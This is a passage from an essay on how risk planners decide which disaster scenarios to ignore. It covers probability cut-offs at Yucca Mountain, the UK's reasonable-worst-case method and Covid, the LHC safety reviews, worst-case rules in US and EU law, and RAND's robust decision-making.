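The accident does count against cut-offs in another way. A plant that withstands a six-metre wave but loses all its power in a fourteen-metre one has what engineers call a cliff edge. A designer who sorts events into those to plan for and those to ignore has no reason to look for cliff edges, because the method doesn't require anyone to ask what happens just beyond the line. Farmer's method would at least have required someone to estimate the larger wave's frequency.

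### De minimis thresholds and Yucca Mountain

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which planners ignore a risk. Older regulators used the word "incredible" instead of a number. Philosophers dispute whether ignoring small probabilities can ever be rational, but regulators usually defend their thresholds on more modest grounds.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, offered two defences. The first concerns exposures such as radiation. *Science and Its Limits* argues that people have always lived with natural radiation, and since humanity has survived, it cannot be very harmful. An extra dose that is small compared with the natural one should therefore be acceptable, and nobody could ever detect its effects anyway. Weinberg's colleague Howard Adler suggested using the standard deviation of the natural background, about 20 millirems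 a year, as the threshold.

But survival is a very low standard. An exposure that killed one person in 10,000 each year would not endanger the species, but it would kill 30,000 people a year in a country of 300 million. The argument also does not apply to accidents such as reactor meltdowns, because humanity has no long record of surviving them.

Weinberg's second defence is practical, and more convincing. He admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that without one the arguments would never end and only the lawyers would benefit. He suggests treating accidents with an estimated probability below about 1 in a billion a year as acts of God, with Congress responsible for compensation above a fixed amount. That would decide who pays after an accident, but it doesn't follow that nobody should try to prevent one.

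US law sets a probability threshold for planning at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed repository for the country's most dangerous nuclear waste. Under section 63.342 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Department of Energy's assessments "shall not include" events with less than one chance in 100,000,000 a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an equivalent limit from the Environmental Protection Agency's standards, one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Because the department must ignore these events, an opponent can't hold up the project by asking it to analyse ever stranger ones.

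For two narrower standards, on groundwater and on people drilling into the waste, the department also leaves out events with a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million. An earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 in a million is therefore included in the main assessment of radiation doses but not in the groundwater assessment. Regulators evidently chose each cut-off to suit the purpose of the assessment.

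### Splitting one event, and adding up many

Suppose that a dam has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any year, and the planner's cut-off is 1 in a million. The dam failure is ten times too likely to ignore. Now an engineer lists it more carefully, by which of four gates jams and which of five depths the reservoir has reached. If the resulting twenty variants are equally likely, each has a probability of

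1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

a year. Every variant falls below the cut-off, so the planner ignores them all, and the town below the dam has no evacuation plan. Nothing about the dam has changed.

The engineer need not be dishonest, because careful analysts break accidents down into chains of component failures, and each chain's probability shrinks as the breakdown becomes more complete. A planner with a numerical cut-off may therefore exclude a scenario because it is detailed. The same detail may lead a planner who grades scenarios by how plausible they sound to include it, since professional analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's research judged more detailed forecasts to be more likely.

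Risks that each fall below the cut-off can together exceed it, even if nobody has split up a larger risk. If 1,000 unrelated disasters each have a chance of 1 in 2 million a year, they all fall below the cut-off, but the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 2.5 per cent over fifty years. Risks also add up across sites. An accident with a chance of 1 in a million a year at one reactor has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, and nearly 5 per cent over fifty years. The operator of a single reactor may reasonably treat the risk as negligible, but the country that licenses the whole fleet should not.

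Regulators have long known about splitting, and they usually respond by fixing the classes of event before anyone estimates a probability. In its draft review plan for Yucca Mountain, the NRC instructed its staff to check whether the Department of Energy had defined events "too narrowly" and so wrongly excluded them. Whenever the department excluded a group of scenarios, staff also had to look at related groups. They had to confirm that the groups did not overlap and together covered every event still in the assessment. Farmer's successors used a tidier scheme, sorting accidents into bands that each covered a factor of ten in frequency and in the size of the release.

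Fixed classes stop the dam engineer from splitting dam failure into causes that each fall below the cut-off, provided that "failure of the dam" is one of the classes. But someone still has to choose how broad a class should be, and a campaigner who wants a far-fetched cause of dam failure in the plan can merge it with more common ones until their combined probability exceeds the cut-off.

The other reply is to cap the total probability of everything left out. If that cap is also 1 in a million a year, dropping two of the twenty dam variants uses it up and the planner must keep the other eighteen, so splitting gains almost nothing. A sensible version would also specify which variants to drop first, because otherwise the planner could drop the two that would drown the most people.

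Farmer's proposal already limited the total, suggesting that all of a reactor's accidents together should cause fewer than 0.01 premature deaths a year on average. Wellock describes a similar informal goal that AEC staff later adopted, of 1 in a million for any major accident and a tenth of that for each scenario. Ten scenarios at their individual limit would use up the total, so meeting the limit for each scenario also meets the overall goal only if few scenarios come close to their limit.

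A cap seems to me the best repair available, but a planner can only add up the events on the list. The total should also include the probability of events nobody has thought of, and that probability alone may well exceed the cap.

### The UK's reasonable worst case

British officials use a looser cut-off when they plan for national emergencies. In the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register, they describe each risk by a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible form of the risk once they have discounted highly unlikely variations. They then score the likelihood and impact of that scenario, each from 1 to 5.

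The definition implies a probability threshold but gives no number, so somebody has to decide which variations are highly unlikely. The scores, however, do have numerical limits. In the 2023 register, the lowest likelihood score covers anything below 0.2 per cent over the period assessed (five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for deliberate attacks), and the highest impact score covers anything that kills more than 1,000 people. These scales are coarsest for the worst cases. A 1 in 1,000 chance scores the same for likelihood as a 1 in a million chance, and a disaster that kills 2,000 people scores the same for deaths as one that kills 500,000.

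Covid-19 tested the method. The 2017 register had one reasonable worst case for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and another for an emerging infectious disease, with up to 100 deaths. Covid was an emerging disease that spread on the scale of pandemic flu, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Officials had accepted that a new disease could arrive and that a respiratory virus could infect half the country, but they had no scenario that combined the two.

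The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised this way of assessing risk. NHS Providers (2024) list five flaws that the Inquiry found:

- Officials relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to deal with the impact of the disease instead of preventing its spread.
- They did not adequately consider how one risk could set off others.
- They failed to appreciate long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people.
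- They did not connect the assessment closely enough to a strategy for dealing with the risk.

The second flaw may partly result from the choice of scenario. If planners assume mass infection in their worst case, they will count hospital beds and mortuary places, and may never ask whether anyone could stop the infections.

Witnesses and the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found somewhat different faults with how officials used the scenario. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, the former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill said that the government acted slowly because it concentrated on how likely the reasonable worst case was, and not enough on what was likely to happen. In a later report, covered in Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80 per cent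 of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, but she still called February 2020 a "lost month".

The label "worst case" may have misled people by making the 80 per cent figure sound like a remote extreme. In March 2020 modellers at Imperial College London calculated that about 81 per cent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus if nobody did anything to slow it, so 80 per cent was roughly what to expect without action. A planner who gets one scenario and no range around it can't easily tell an expected outcome from an extreme one.

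The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments move away from "single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a wider range of scenarios that represent the different risks. The government responded in January 2025 and published a new register that month. Officials now revise the underlying assessment continuously instead of on a fixed cycle, and they ran a national pandemic exercise in autumn 2025. The changes so far look partial, because the 2025 register still described its risks by reasonable worst cases. Revising a scenario more often helps when the facts change, but it would not have filled the gap between the two disease scenarios of 2017.

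More scenarios might have filled it. The Inquiry's later report, in a passage reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), says that the more scenarios planners consider in advance, the better placed decision-makers will be. This is probably true if considering a scenario takes no time or effort. But for an office with a fixed staff, the advice brings back the problem Furedi raised, because it sets no stopping point. The earlier recommendation was better on this point, since planners can stop once their scenarios represent the main ways a risk could unfold, though it is hard to know what those ways are.

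### What if nobody can estimate the probability?

A small probability is not always hard to estimate. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, point out that any set of numbers in the UK lottery had exactly 1 chance in 13,983,816 of winning. We know this because we know how the draw works. For rare disasters they identify six sources of error:

- There are too few similar past events to count.
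- The record is out of date, or too short to contain the extremes.
- Analysts use the wrong statistical model.
- They mistake a correlation for a cause.
- They misjudge probabilities in predictable ways, for example by giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind.
- They look at the problem from one habitual angle.

Goodwin and Wright cite the stock market crash of October 1987 as a case where the model was wrong. If share prices followed a normal distribution, as many financial models assumed, a fall that large should not have happened in several billion lifetimes of the universe. Goodwin and Wright also examine expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and other methods, and find fundamental weaknesses in all of them for rare events.

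The early nuclear estimates show how large the errors can be. Wellock describes a dispute around 1970 over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. General Electric, which sold reactors, put it at about 1 in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put it at 1 in 1,000. Their adviser Stephen Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense". The estimates differed by a factor of about 400 billion, so a regulator could have moved the cut-off from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion without changing either side's conclusion. The two sides disagreed partly over failures with a common cause. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, and a calculation that treats the relays as independent leaves out such failures.

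The possibility that an analysis is wrong often matters more than its result. Suppose a regulator was 99 per cent confident in General Electric's figure and thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the AEC's was right. The overall probability would be

0.99 × 1/400 trillion + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

Almost all of the total comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. To justify a total below 1 in a million, the regulator would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the AEC's staff were mistaken.

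Experience cannot settle such questions quickly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an accident happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years, operators would need about 30 million reactor-years without one. A fleet of 1,000 reactors would take about 30,000 years to reach that total.

Regulators can make a cut-off less sensitive to bad estimates by replacing the best guess with a cautious upper limit. A Canadian working group proposed in 1978 that applicants for reactor licences could not claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for their special safety systems, whatever their own calculations showed. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, this was meant to compensate for uncertainty and to make applicants think about limiting an accident as well as preventing it. They also report that Bowen preferred keeping a moderate limit, and requiring about 99 per cent confidence that a plant met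 it, to demanding ever smaller probabilities for catastrophes. Excluding an event is much safer if even the cautious figure falls below the cut-off.

Estimates can also be useful when their absolute values are unreliable. The study that the AEC commissioned from Norman Rasmussen in 1972 was so heavily criticized that the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. Yet, as Wellock notes, it had identified safety weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. Planners can rank the routes to disaster if the estimates are roughly right relative to each other, but applying a cut-off requires more, because they have to know whether each probability is above or below a particular number.

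It may be impossible to justify a low upper limit on the probability of a new kind of danger. Betz's dilemma about unverified possibilities then returns as a question about the burden of proof. If planners must show that a scenario is below the cut-off before dropping it, they can exclude very little, but if they include only scenarios shown to be above the cut-off, they repeat TEPCO's mistake.

The Yucca Mountain regulations avoid the dilemma in one place by not requiring a probability. Geologists can study past eruptions and earthquakes around the mountain, but nobody can say how often people will drill into it over the next 10,000 years. Presumably for that reason, the regulators wrote the scenario themselves. A crew looking for groundwater, using today's methods, drills once through a decayed waste package and leaves the hole badly sealed. The department has to show that the resulting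 dose would stay within a limit, and it can't meet that requirement by arguing that the drilling is unlikely. It must also assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they are at the time of the licence application. The drilling scenario leaves out people who dig up the waste on purpose, and the regulators didn't have to estimate how likely that was in order to exclude it.

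## Is it enough to require a known mechanism?

A planner who cannot estimate a disaster's probability may still be able to say how it would happen. Mechanism-based screening uses that account to decide whether the scenario belongs in the plan. The procedure has four steps:

1. State the whole causal chain, from the first event to the harm, in enough detail for a critic to attack any part of it.
2. Test each link against known constraints, such as physical laws, past measurements or the limits of real equipment, and drop the scenario if any link fails.
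3. Record why the scenario stays in the plan or drops out.
4. Reopen the file when someone learns something that bears on a link.

Edward Yardeni feared that the millennium bug could cause a famine. Under a rule requiring a known mechanism, the plan would have covered that famine only if someone had named the computer failures that could stop food deliveries and explained why nobody could go back to paper records before the shops ran out.

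Splitting a scenario into variants can exclude it under a probability cut-off, but not under a rule that requires a known mechanism. Twenty variants of a dam failure may each be too unlikely to meet the cut-off, but all of them have a clear mechanism, so they all remain under consideration.

Betz's dilemma about unverified possibilities also applies to untested links in a mechanism, but it is milder there because one link is much easier to research than a whole catastrophe.

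### Screening a nuclear waste repository

Engineers who plan nuclear waste repositories have made this kind of screening routine. One account is in DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report that the Department of Energy (DOE) wrote for the site. DOE didn't start from whole disasters. It first listed the parts from which a disaster could be made, called features, events and processes:

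- A feature is an object, structure or condition, such as a waste package.
- An event is brief compared with the thousands of years under study, such as magma breaking into the repository.
- A process goes on for all or much of that time, such as corrosion of the packages.

According to *Yucca Mountain Feature, Event, and Process (FEP) Analysis*, the project started with an international list that other countries' waste programmes had contributed to. Staff added items specific to the site and the design, then revised the list with specialists in preliminary, interim and final rounds. They screened each item, combined the ones they kept into scenarios, screened the scenarios by the same criteria, and put the remaining scenarios into a computer model of the repository. A separate report, *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment*, gives the decision on each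 item and the technical reasons for it.

Listing parts is a good answer to Furedi's complaint that anything can go wrong. People can tell endless stories about a repository, but the number of things in and around it is limited, and a critic can check whether a particular one is on the list. The list can still be incomplete, and borrowing other countries' lists won't reveal a process that every country's engineers have overlooked.

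The project dropped items for low probability, low consequence, or inconsistency with the regulations. Lack of a known mechanism was not one of the grounds, though an event that broke a physical law would presumably have been dropped as improbable. Mechanisms did help decide which items were listed in the first place. Requiring a known mechanism would not have excluded criticality, a nuclear chain reaction in the buried waste, because physicists know how one starts. DOE screened it by calculating probabilities to compare with the legal cut-off.

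So at Yucca Mountain, requiring a known mechanism was not a complete stopping rule. The requirement works best for ruling out scenarios with a missing or broken link in the causal chain. Planners need another rule for the many dangers whose mechanisms are well understood.

### The collider reviews

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Besides the black holes that Betz discussed, people feared three other results of its collisions:

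- They might create a bubble of a more stable kind of vacuum, which would spread and destroy everything it reached.
- They might create magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that could break up protons.
- They might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of the same.

CERN commissioned two reviews, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Neither review found any danger.

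The main argument in the 2008 review is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some have far more energy than the collider's protons. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary target needs about 10^17 electronvolts to match an LHC collision. About 5 × 10^-14 cosmic rays with at least that energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth per second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10^18 square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the number of such collisions so far is roughly

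5 × 10^-14 × 5 × 10^18 × 1.4 × 10^17 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22

Ellis and colleagues expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over the life of the experiments. Cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, through about a billion. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives a separate count for the Earth of 6 × 10^22 collisions in four billion years, which roughly agrees.

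This argument doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism. If collisions at these energies could destroy a planet by some process that no physicist has imagined, cosmic rays should have set it off long ago. That makes it stronger than the argument Betz criticised, which relied on there being no consistent theory of dangerous black holes. The most convincing part of the review was therefore a very long safety record rather than mechanism-based screening.

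However, the two kinds of collision differ in a way that matters. Two beams that meet head-on leave any heavy new particle moving slowly, while a cosmic ray that hits a stationary target throws its products forward at great speed. A fast black hole might pass straight through the Earth and do no harm. A slow one could stay inside and grow. The Earth's survival therefore doesn't settle the matter alone, and here the reviewers had to go back to mechanisms. For black holes they gave a series of replies, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

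- Any microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree that this radiation is real, but no experiment has detected it directly.
- If black holes don't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, because they form from charged quarks. The Earth and the Sun would slow and stop a charged black hole however fast it was going, so billions would have collected inside both by now, with no visible effect.
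- A black hole might lose its charge. But the process that would remove it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation, so black holes that could not evaporate would probably stay charged.
- If they are stable and neutral all the same, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Either the black holes would have destroyed these stars long before now, and astronomers can see that they are still there, or they grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years.

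The safety argument about strangelets also needed more support. An earlier study had cited the survival of the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. That evidence depended on an assumption about how fast any strangelets would be moving, since the lunar surface might break up fast ones before they did harm. Later measurements at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States supported the assumption. They also supported a model in which the collisions are far too hot for strangelets to form, and the reviewers compared the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

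The reviews also show planners reconsidering a scenario they had dismissed. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, CERN's first review relied on evaporation to dismiss the black hole scenario, and the second relied almost entirely on cosmic rays. The detailed argument depended on eight white dwarfs. The second review was less specific about the stars and more confident in its conclusion than the technical paper behind it, and a CERN committee then called the result "proof". CERN did well to look again, but it kept a poor record of why it dropped the scenario. To know when to reconsider it, planners need to know that the dismissal depends on those eight stars.

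### What if the safety argument is wrong?

As the reactor shutdown estimates showed, a small doubt about a safety argument can outweigh its result. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report can only give the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

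P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it has a flaw. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/1,000,000

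The answer is a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the second term. A screener who drops a scenario because one link is impossible has in effect set P(X|A) to zero, which removes only the first term.

Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may do better, but their arguments can be long. An influential analysis for RHIC took about 30 steps to reach a bound of 2 in a billion a year on the risk from strangelets. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, over a million times larger than the bound.

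That analysis did turn out to have a flaw. Its authors had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, whether such planets are common or extremely rare. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake. The surviving white dwarfs are better evidence, since we could have been here to notice that other stars were missing. (This doesn't help with vacuum bubbles, which would have destroyed us along with the stars.)

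Very small probability estimates mean little under these conditions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that he had overlooked something was surely greater, as it would be for anyone.

The formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, though, because the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance. The table keeps the report's figure of 1 in a billion and varies the other two numbers.

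| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

In the last row, doubting the argument only doubles the reported risk. When a safety argument turns out to be flawed, the estimated danger is usually about what it was before the argument, and sometimes lower. For example, when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC analysis, their new bound on the risk was below 1 in a trillion a year.

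Ord and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the people who want to run the experiment. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think it would be overly bold to assume so without a further argument. It seems fair to demand that extra work for the LHC, where a delay would have been a modest loss. As a general rule, the demand would be hard to satisfy, because the further argument could also be flawed.

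They more practically suggest looking for several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. CERN's replies on black holes work roughly like this, with the added strength that the second covers the failure of the first. If the physics behind evaporation is wrong, black holes probably keep their charge, and the Earth's own record becomes relevant again. A screener can ask whether any dropped scenario would still be dropped if the main reason for dropping it failed.

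One objection to the formula is that it forbids everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They too are relying on mechanisms, which is sensible here because a mechanism gives a planner a reason to think that one choice is more dangerous than the other. But the reply works only until somebody offers a story about how dropping the pencil could destroy the world. The planner then has to judge whether the story is plausible, which is a judgement of probability even if nobody writes down a number.

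### Worst cases in American law

American officials tried both approaches, first a duty to analyse the worst case and then a test of evidence. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the process, added a rule about missing information. An agency that could not get important facts, or could get them only at exorbitant cost, could still proceed, but it had to analyse the worst case and say how likely it was.

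The first appeals court to interpret the rule did so in 1983, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*. According to *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, the case concerned a port project at Galveston, Texas, where a supertanker could spill its oil into a large estuary. The rule suited this case because tanker leaks are well understood and a tanker's capacity limits the size of a spill. But the rule itself set no limit on how far agencies should go in imagining the worst.

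That August the Council proposed applying the duty only to scenarios above a probability threshold. Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, defended the existing rule. He said it applied only in rare but important cases, where an agency wanted to take an action whose effects were unknown and might be severe. Others feared that a threshold would weaken the analysis of unlikely catastrophes, and the Council withdrew the proposal in 1984.

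Two years later it repealed the worst-case duty altogether. Its notice in the Federal Register (1986) complained that the duty could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation", which is very close to what Furedi would write about possibilism in 2009. Under the new rule, an agency that could not get the missing information had to do four things:

- state that the information was missing;
- explain why it mattered;
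- summarise the credible scientific evidence;
- evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept.

Unlikely catastrophes remained in scope if the analysis of them had credible scientific evidence behind it, was not "pure conjecture", and fell within the "rule of reason". Under that doctrine, courts excuse agencies from discussing remote and highly speculative effects.

The Council avoided a narrow definition of credible evidence because it thought no single definition would suit every project. That left room for manipulation, since the agency that judged the evidence was usually the one that wanted the project. To limit this, the Council required agencies to report responsible opposing views. Agencies also still had to obtain missing information that was essential to the choice, unless the cost was exorbitant. This second duty matters more for a stopping rule, because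 without it an agency could ensure that there was no credible evidence of a danger by not looking for any.

The text of the new rule is mostly evidence against Weiss's claim, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, that the Council had replaced worst-case analysis with a probability threshold. The old rule had required agencies to indicate how probable the worst case was, while the new one made this optional and expressly included low-probability catastrophes. A very unlikely danger, such as a large asteroid impact, could still have good evidence behind it. Weiss's claim has some support in the rule of reason, however, because a court that excuses an agency from discussing "remote" effects is at least partly judging how likely they are.

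*Worst Case Analysis* (O'Meara, 1989) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, kept ordering agencies to analyse worst cases after the repeal, reasoning that the duty came from older court decisions. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected this, held that the Act did not require worst-case analysis, and accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's new rule. In 2025 the agency rescinded all its regulations under the Act, including this one.

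### The Pfizer judgment

The Court of First Instance (2002), then the EU's second-highest court, reached a similar standard in a case about antibiotics in animal feed. The EU had banned certain antibiotics because officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that medicines would stop working. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, argued that the EU had assessed the risk badly and misapplied the precautionary principle. The court rejected all of the company's claims, according to a case summary by the UN's environment agency (UNEP, 2002).

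*Precautionary Principle*, an article on the case law, quotes the two limits the court set. Officials can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. A ban can therefore rest on a causal chain with some uncertain links, but not on one made up of guesses.

Both the American and the European standards excluded conjecture without requiring proof, but the American one applied to whether an agency had to write about a danger, and the European one to whether officials could take a product off the market. Writing a few more pages costs much less than banning a product, so it would be reasonable to require less evidence in the American case. A single standard for every purpose would either prevent some worthwhile inquiries or allow bans based on weak evidence.

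The European court also said that a risk assessment should "assess the degree of probability" of harm as well as its seriousness. Officials had to do this, even if only roughly.

### Harms that nobody could explain beforehand

The hardest cases for mechanism-based screening are harms that began before anyone could explain how they would happen. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930, partly because the gases aren't flammable or poisonous and react with almost nothing. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. By then the gases had been escaping for over forty years, during which a planner who required a known mechanism would have had no ozone scenario to consider.

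Planners can know a mechanism and still miss its worst effects. In 1985 British scientists reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica far greater than models of the damage from CFCs had predicted. The models had omitted reactions on cloud particles in the polar stratosphere. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

Ord and colleagues describe a similar omission in a nuclear test. In March 1954 American scientists exploded a device called Castle Bravo in the Pacific. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high. They understood the theory, so a better check could have caught the mistake. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the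 Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. A better check could not have caught his mistake, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the planet.

Defenders of the rule can reply that unknown mechanisms call for research, not preparation. Nobody in 1950 could have prepared sensibly for ozone loss without knowing what to prepare for, but researchers could have asked where all the CFCs were going. A similar question later led Molina and Rowland to find that CFCs could destroy ozone. The harm also built up slowly enough for governments to act on what the research found.

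The first weakness of this reply is that research also needs a stopping rule, since there are more unknown mechanisms than scientists. The collider reviews suggest an easy way to choose what to study: ask whether nature has already done the same thing on the same scale. Nature had done what the LHC would do many times over. It had not done the same with CFCs, because it produces hardly any, while industry was releasing large amounts of a gas that doesn't break down near the ground. This test would flag many new products, most of them harmless, so it could justify only inexpensive steps such as measuring where a substance ends up.

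The second weakness of requiring a known mechanism is that researchers may not find the mechanism before the harm occurs. Researchers found the ozone problem in time to limit it, but the people downwind of Castle Bravo had no such warning. For sudden harms, a planner has to leave a margin for mechanisms that nobody has listed. A larger exclusion zone around the test would have protected the fishing boat, and planners could have ordered one without knowing about lithium-7.

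## Can plans be tested against many scenarios instead?

Graded possibilities, probability cut-offs and mechanism-based screening all sort scenarios before anyone has chosen a plan. Robust decision-making, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, starts with the plans a decision-maker could adopt. Analysts run each plan through many computed futures and look for those in which a different plan would be better. Lempert and Popper trace the method to the early 1990s, when one of them was working on climate change and the other on Eastern Europe's move to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how to use imperfect computer models to plan for a war that might differ from the last one.

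### How robust decision-making works

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, begin with four lists:

- the actions the decision-maker could take;
- the uncertain facts that the decision-maker can't control;
- the models that connect actions and facts to results;
- the measures by which the interested parties would judge those results.

A future is one setting of the uncertain facts together with one model of how the world works. A computer combines futures with plans to produce a scenario ensemble, which may contain anything from hundreds to millions of cases. The analyst then calculates each plan's regret in each future:

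regret = best result that any available plan achieves in that future − this plan's result

Suppose a town can build no wall, a low wall for $50 million or a high wall for $200 million. A one-metre surge would do $400 million of damage to an unprotected town. A two-metre surge would do $600 million of damage unless the town had the high wall. The table gives each plan's total cost in millions of dollars, with its regret in brackets. (For costs, regret is the plan's cost minus the lowest cost available in that future.)

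| Plan | No surge | One-metre surge | Two-metre surge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 (0) | 400 (350) | 600 (400) | 400 |
| Low wall | 50 (50) | 50 (0) | 650 (450) | 450 |
| High wall | 200 (200) | 200 (150) | 200 (0) | 200 |

A planner who minimizes the largest possible regret builds the high wall, as does one who uses the older max-min rule, which compares plans only by their worst outcomes. Suppose the planner also considers a future in which an asteroid destroys the town, a loss of $10 billion that no wall could prevent. Under max-min, the planner should now build nothing, because the asteroid is every plan's worst outcome and a wall only adds to the total cost. The largest regrets stay at 400, 450 and 200, so the planner who uses regret still builds the high wall. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* criticizes max-min for a different reason.

 
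That paper (2025), which covers the models economists use for climate policy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative.

Ignoring catastrophes that no plan can affect already excludes many conceivable harms. The RAND researchers look for a plan with small regret across most of the ensemble, search for the futures in which it does badly, revise it and search again. They don't simply pick the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule that can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters.

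Their demonstration concerned economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, in a rich North and a poor South. One plan required both regions to stop the growth of pollution by 2010. The computer found a future in which cleaning up the South cost about ten times what it had historically, while the environment could tolerate nearly ten times the current pollution. In that future, the plan wrecked the Southern economy for little benefit. It scored −7 per cent on one measure of human welfare, while the best alternative scored 6 per cent, a regret of 13 points.

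The researchers then added a safety valve, which relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1 per cent of GDP. The revised plan still failed in some futures. In the worst of them, pollution set off waves of epidemics and Southern leaders cared nothing about health. The plan scored −10 there, while the best alternative scored −2. But the plan's regret exceeded 2 per cent in only 51 of 2,278 futures.

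### Finding what the failures have in common

To use a list of 51 bad futures, a minister needs to know what they have in common, and scenario discovery is a way to find out. The analyst treats each future as a point in a space with one dimension for each uncertainty. A common algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box around all the points. It trims thin slices off the sides, choosing the cuts that most increase the share of failures among the remaining points. The analyst then translates the sides of the final box into a short description, such as "the sea rises quickly and the building lasts more than fifty years".

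Analysts judge the box by its coverage, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, the share of points inside it that are failures. Trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analyst has to decide when to stop. The description omits any failures left outside the box, even though the plan still fails in those cases.

### How likely would it have to be?

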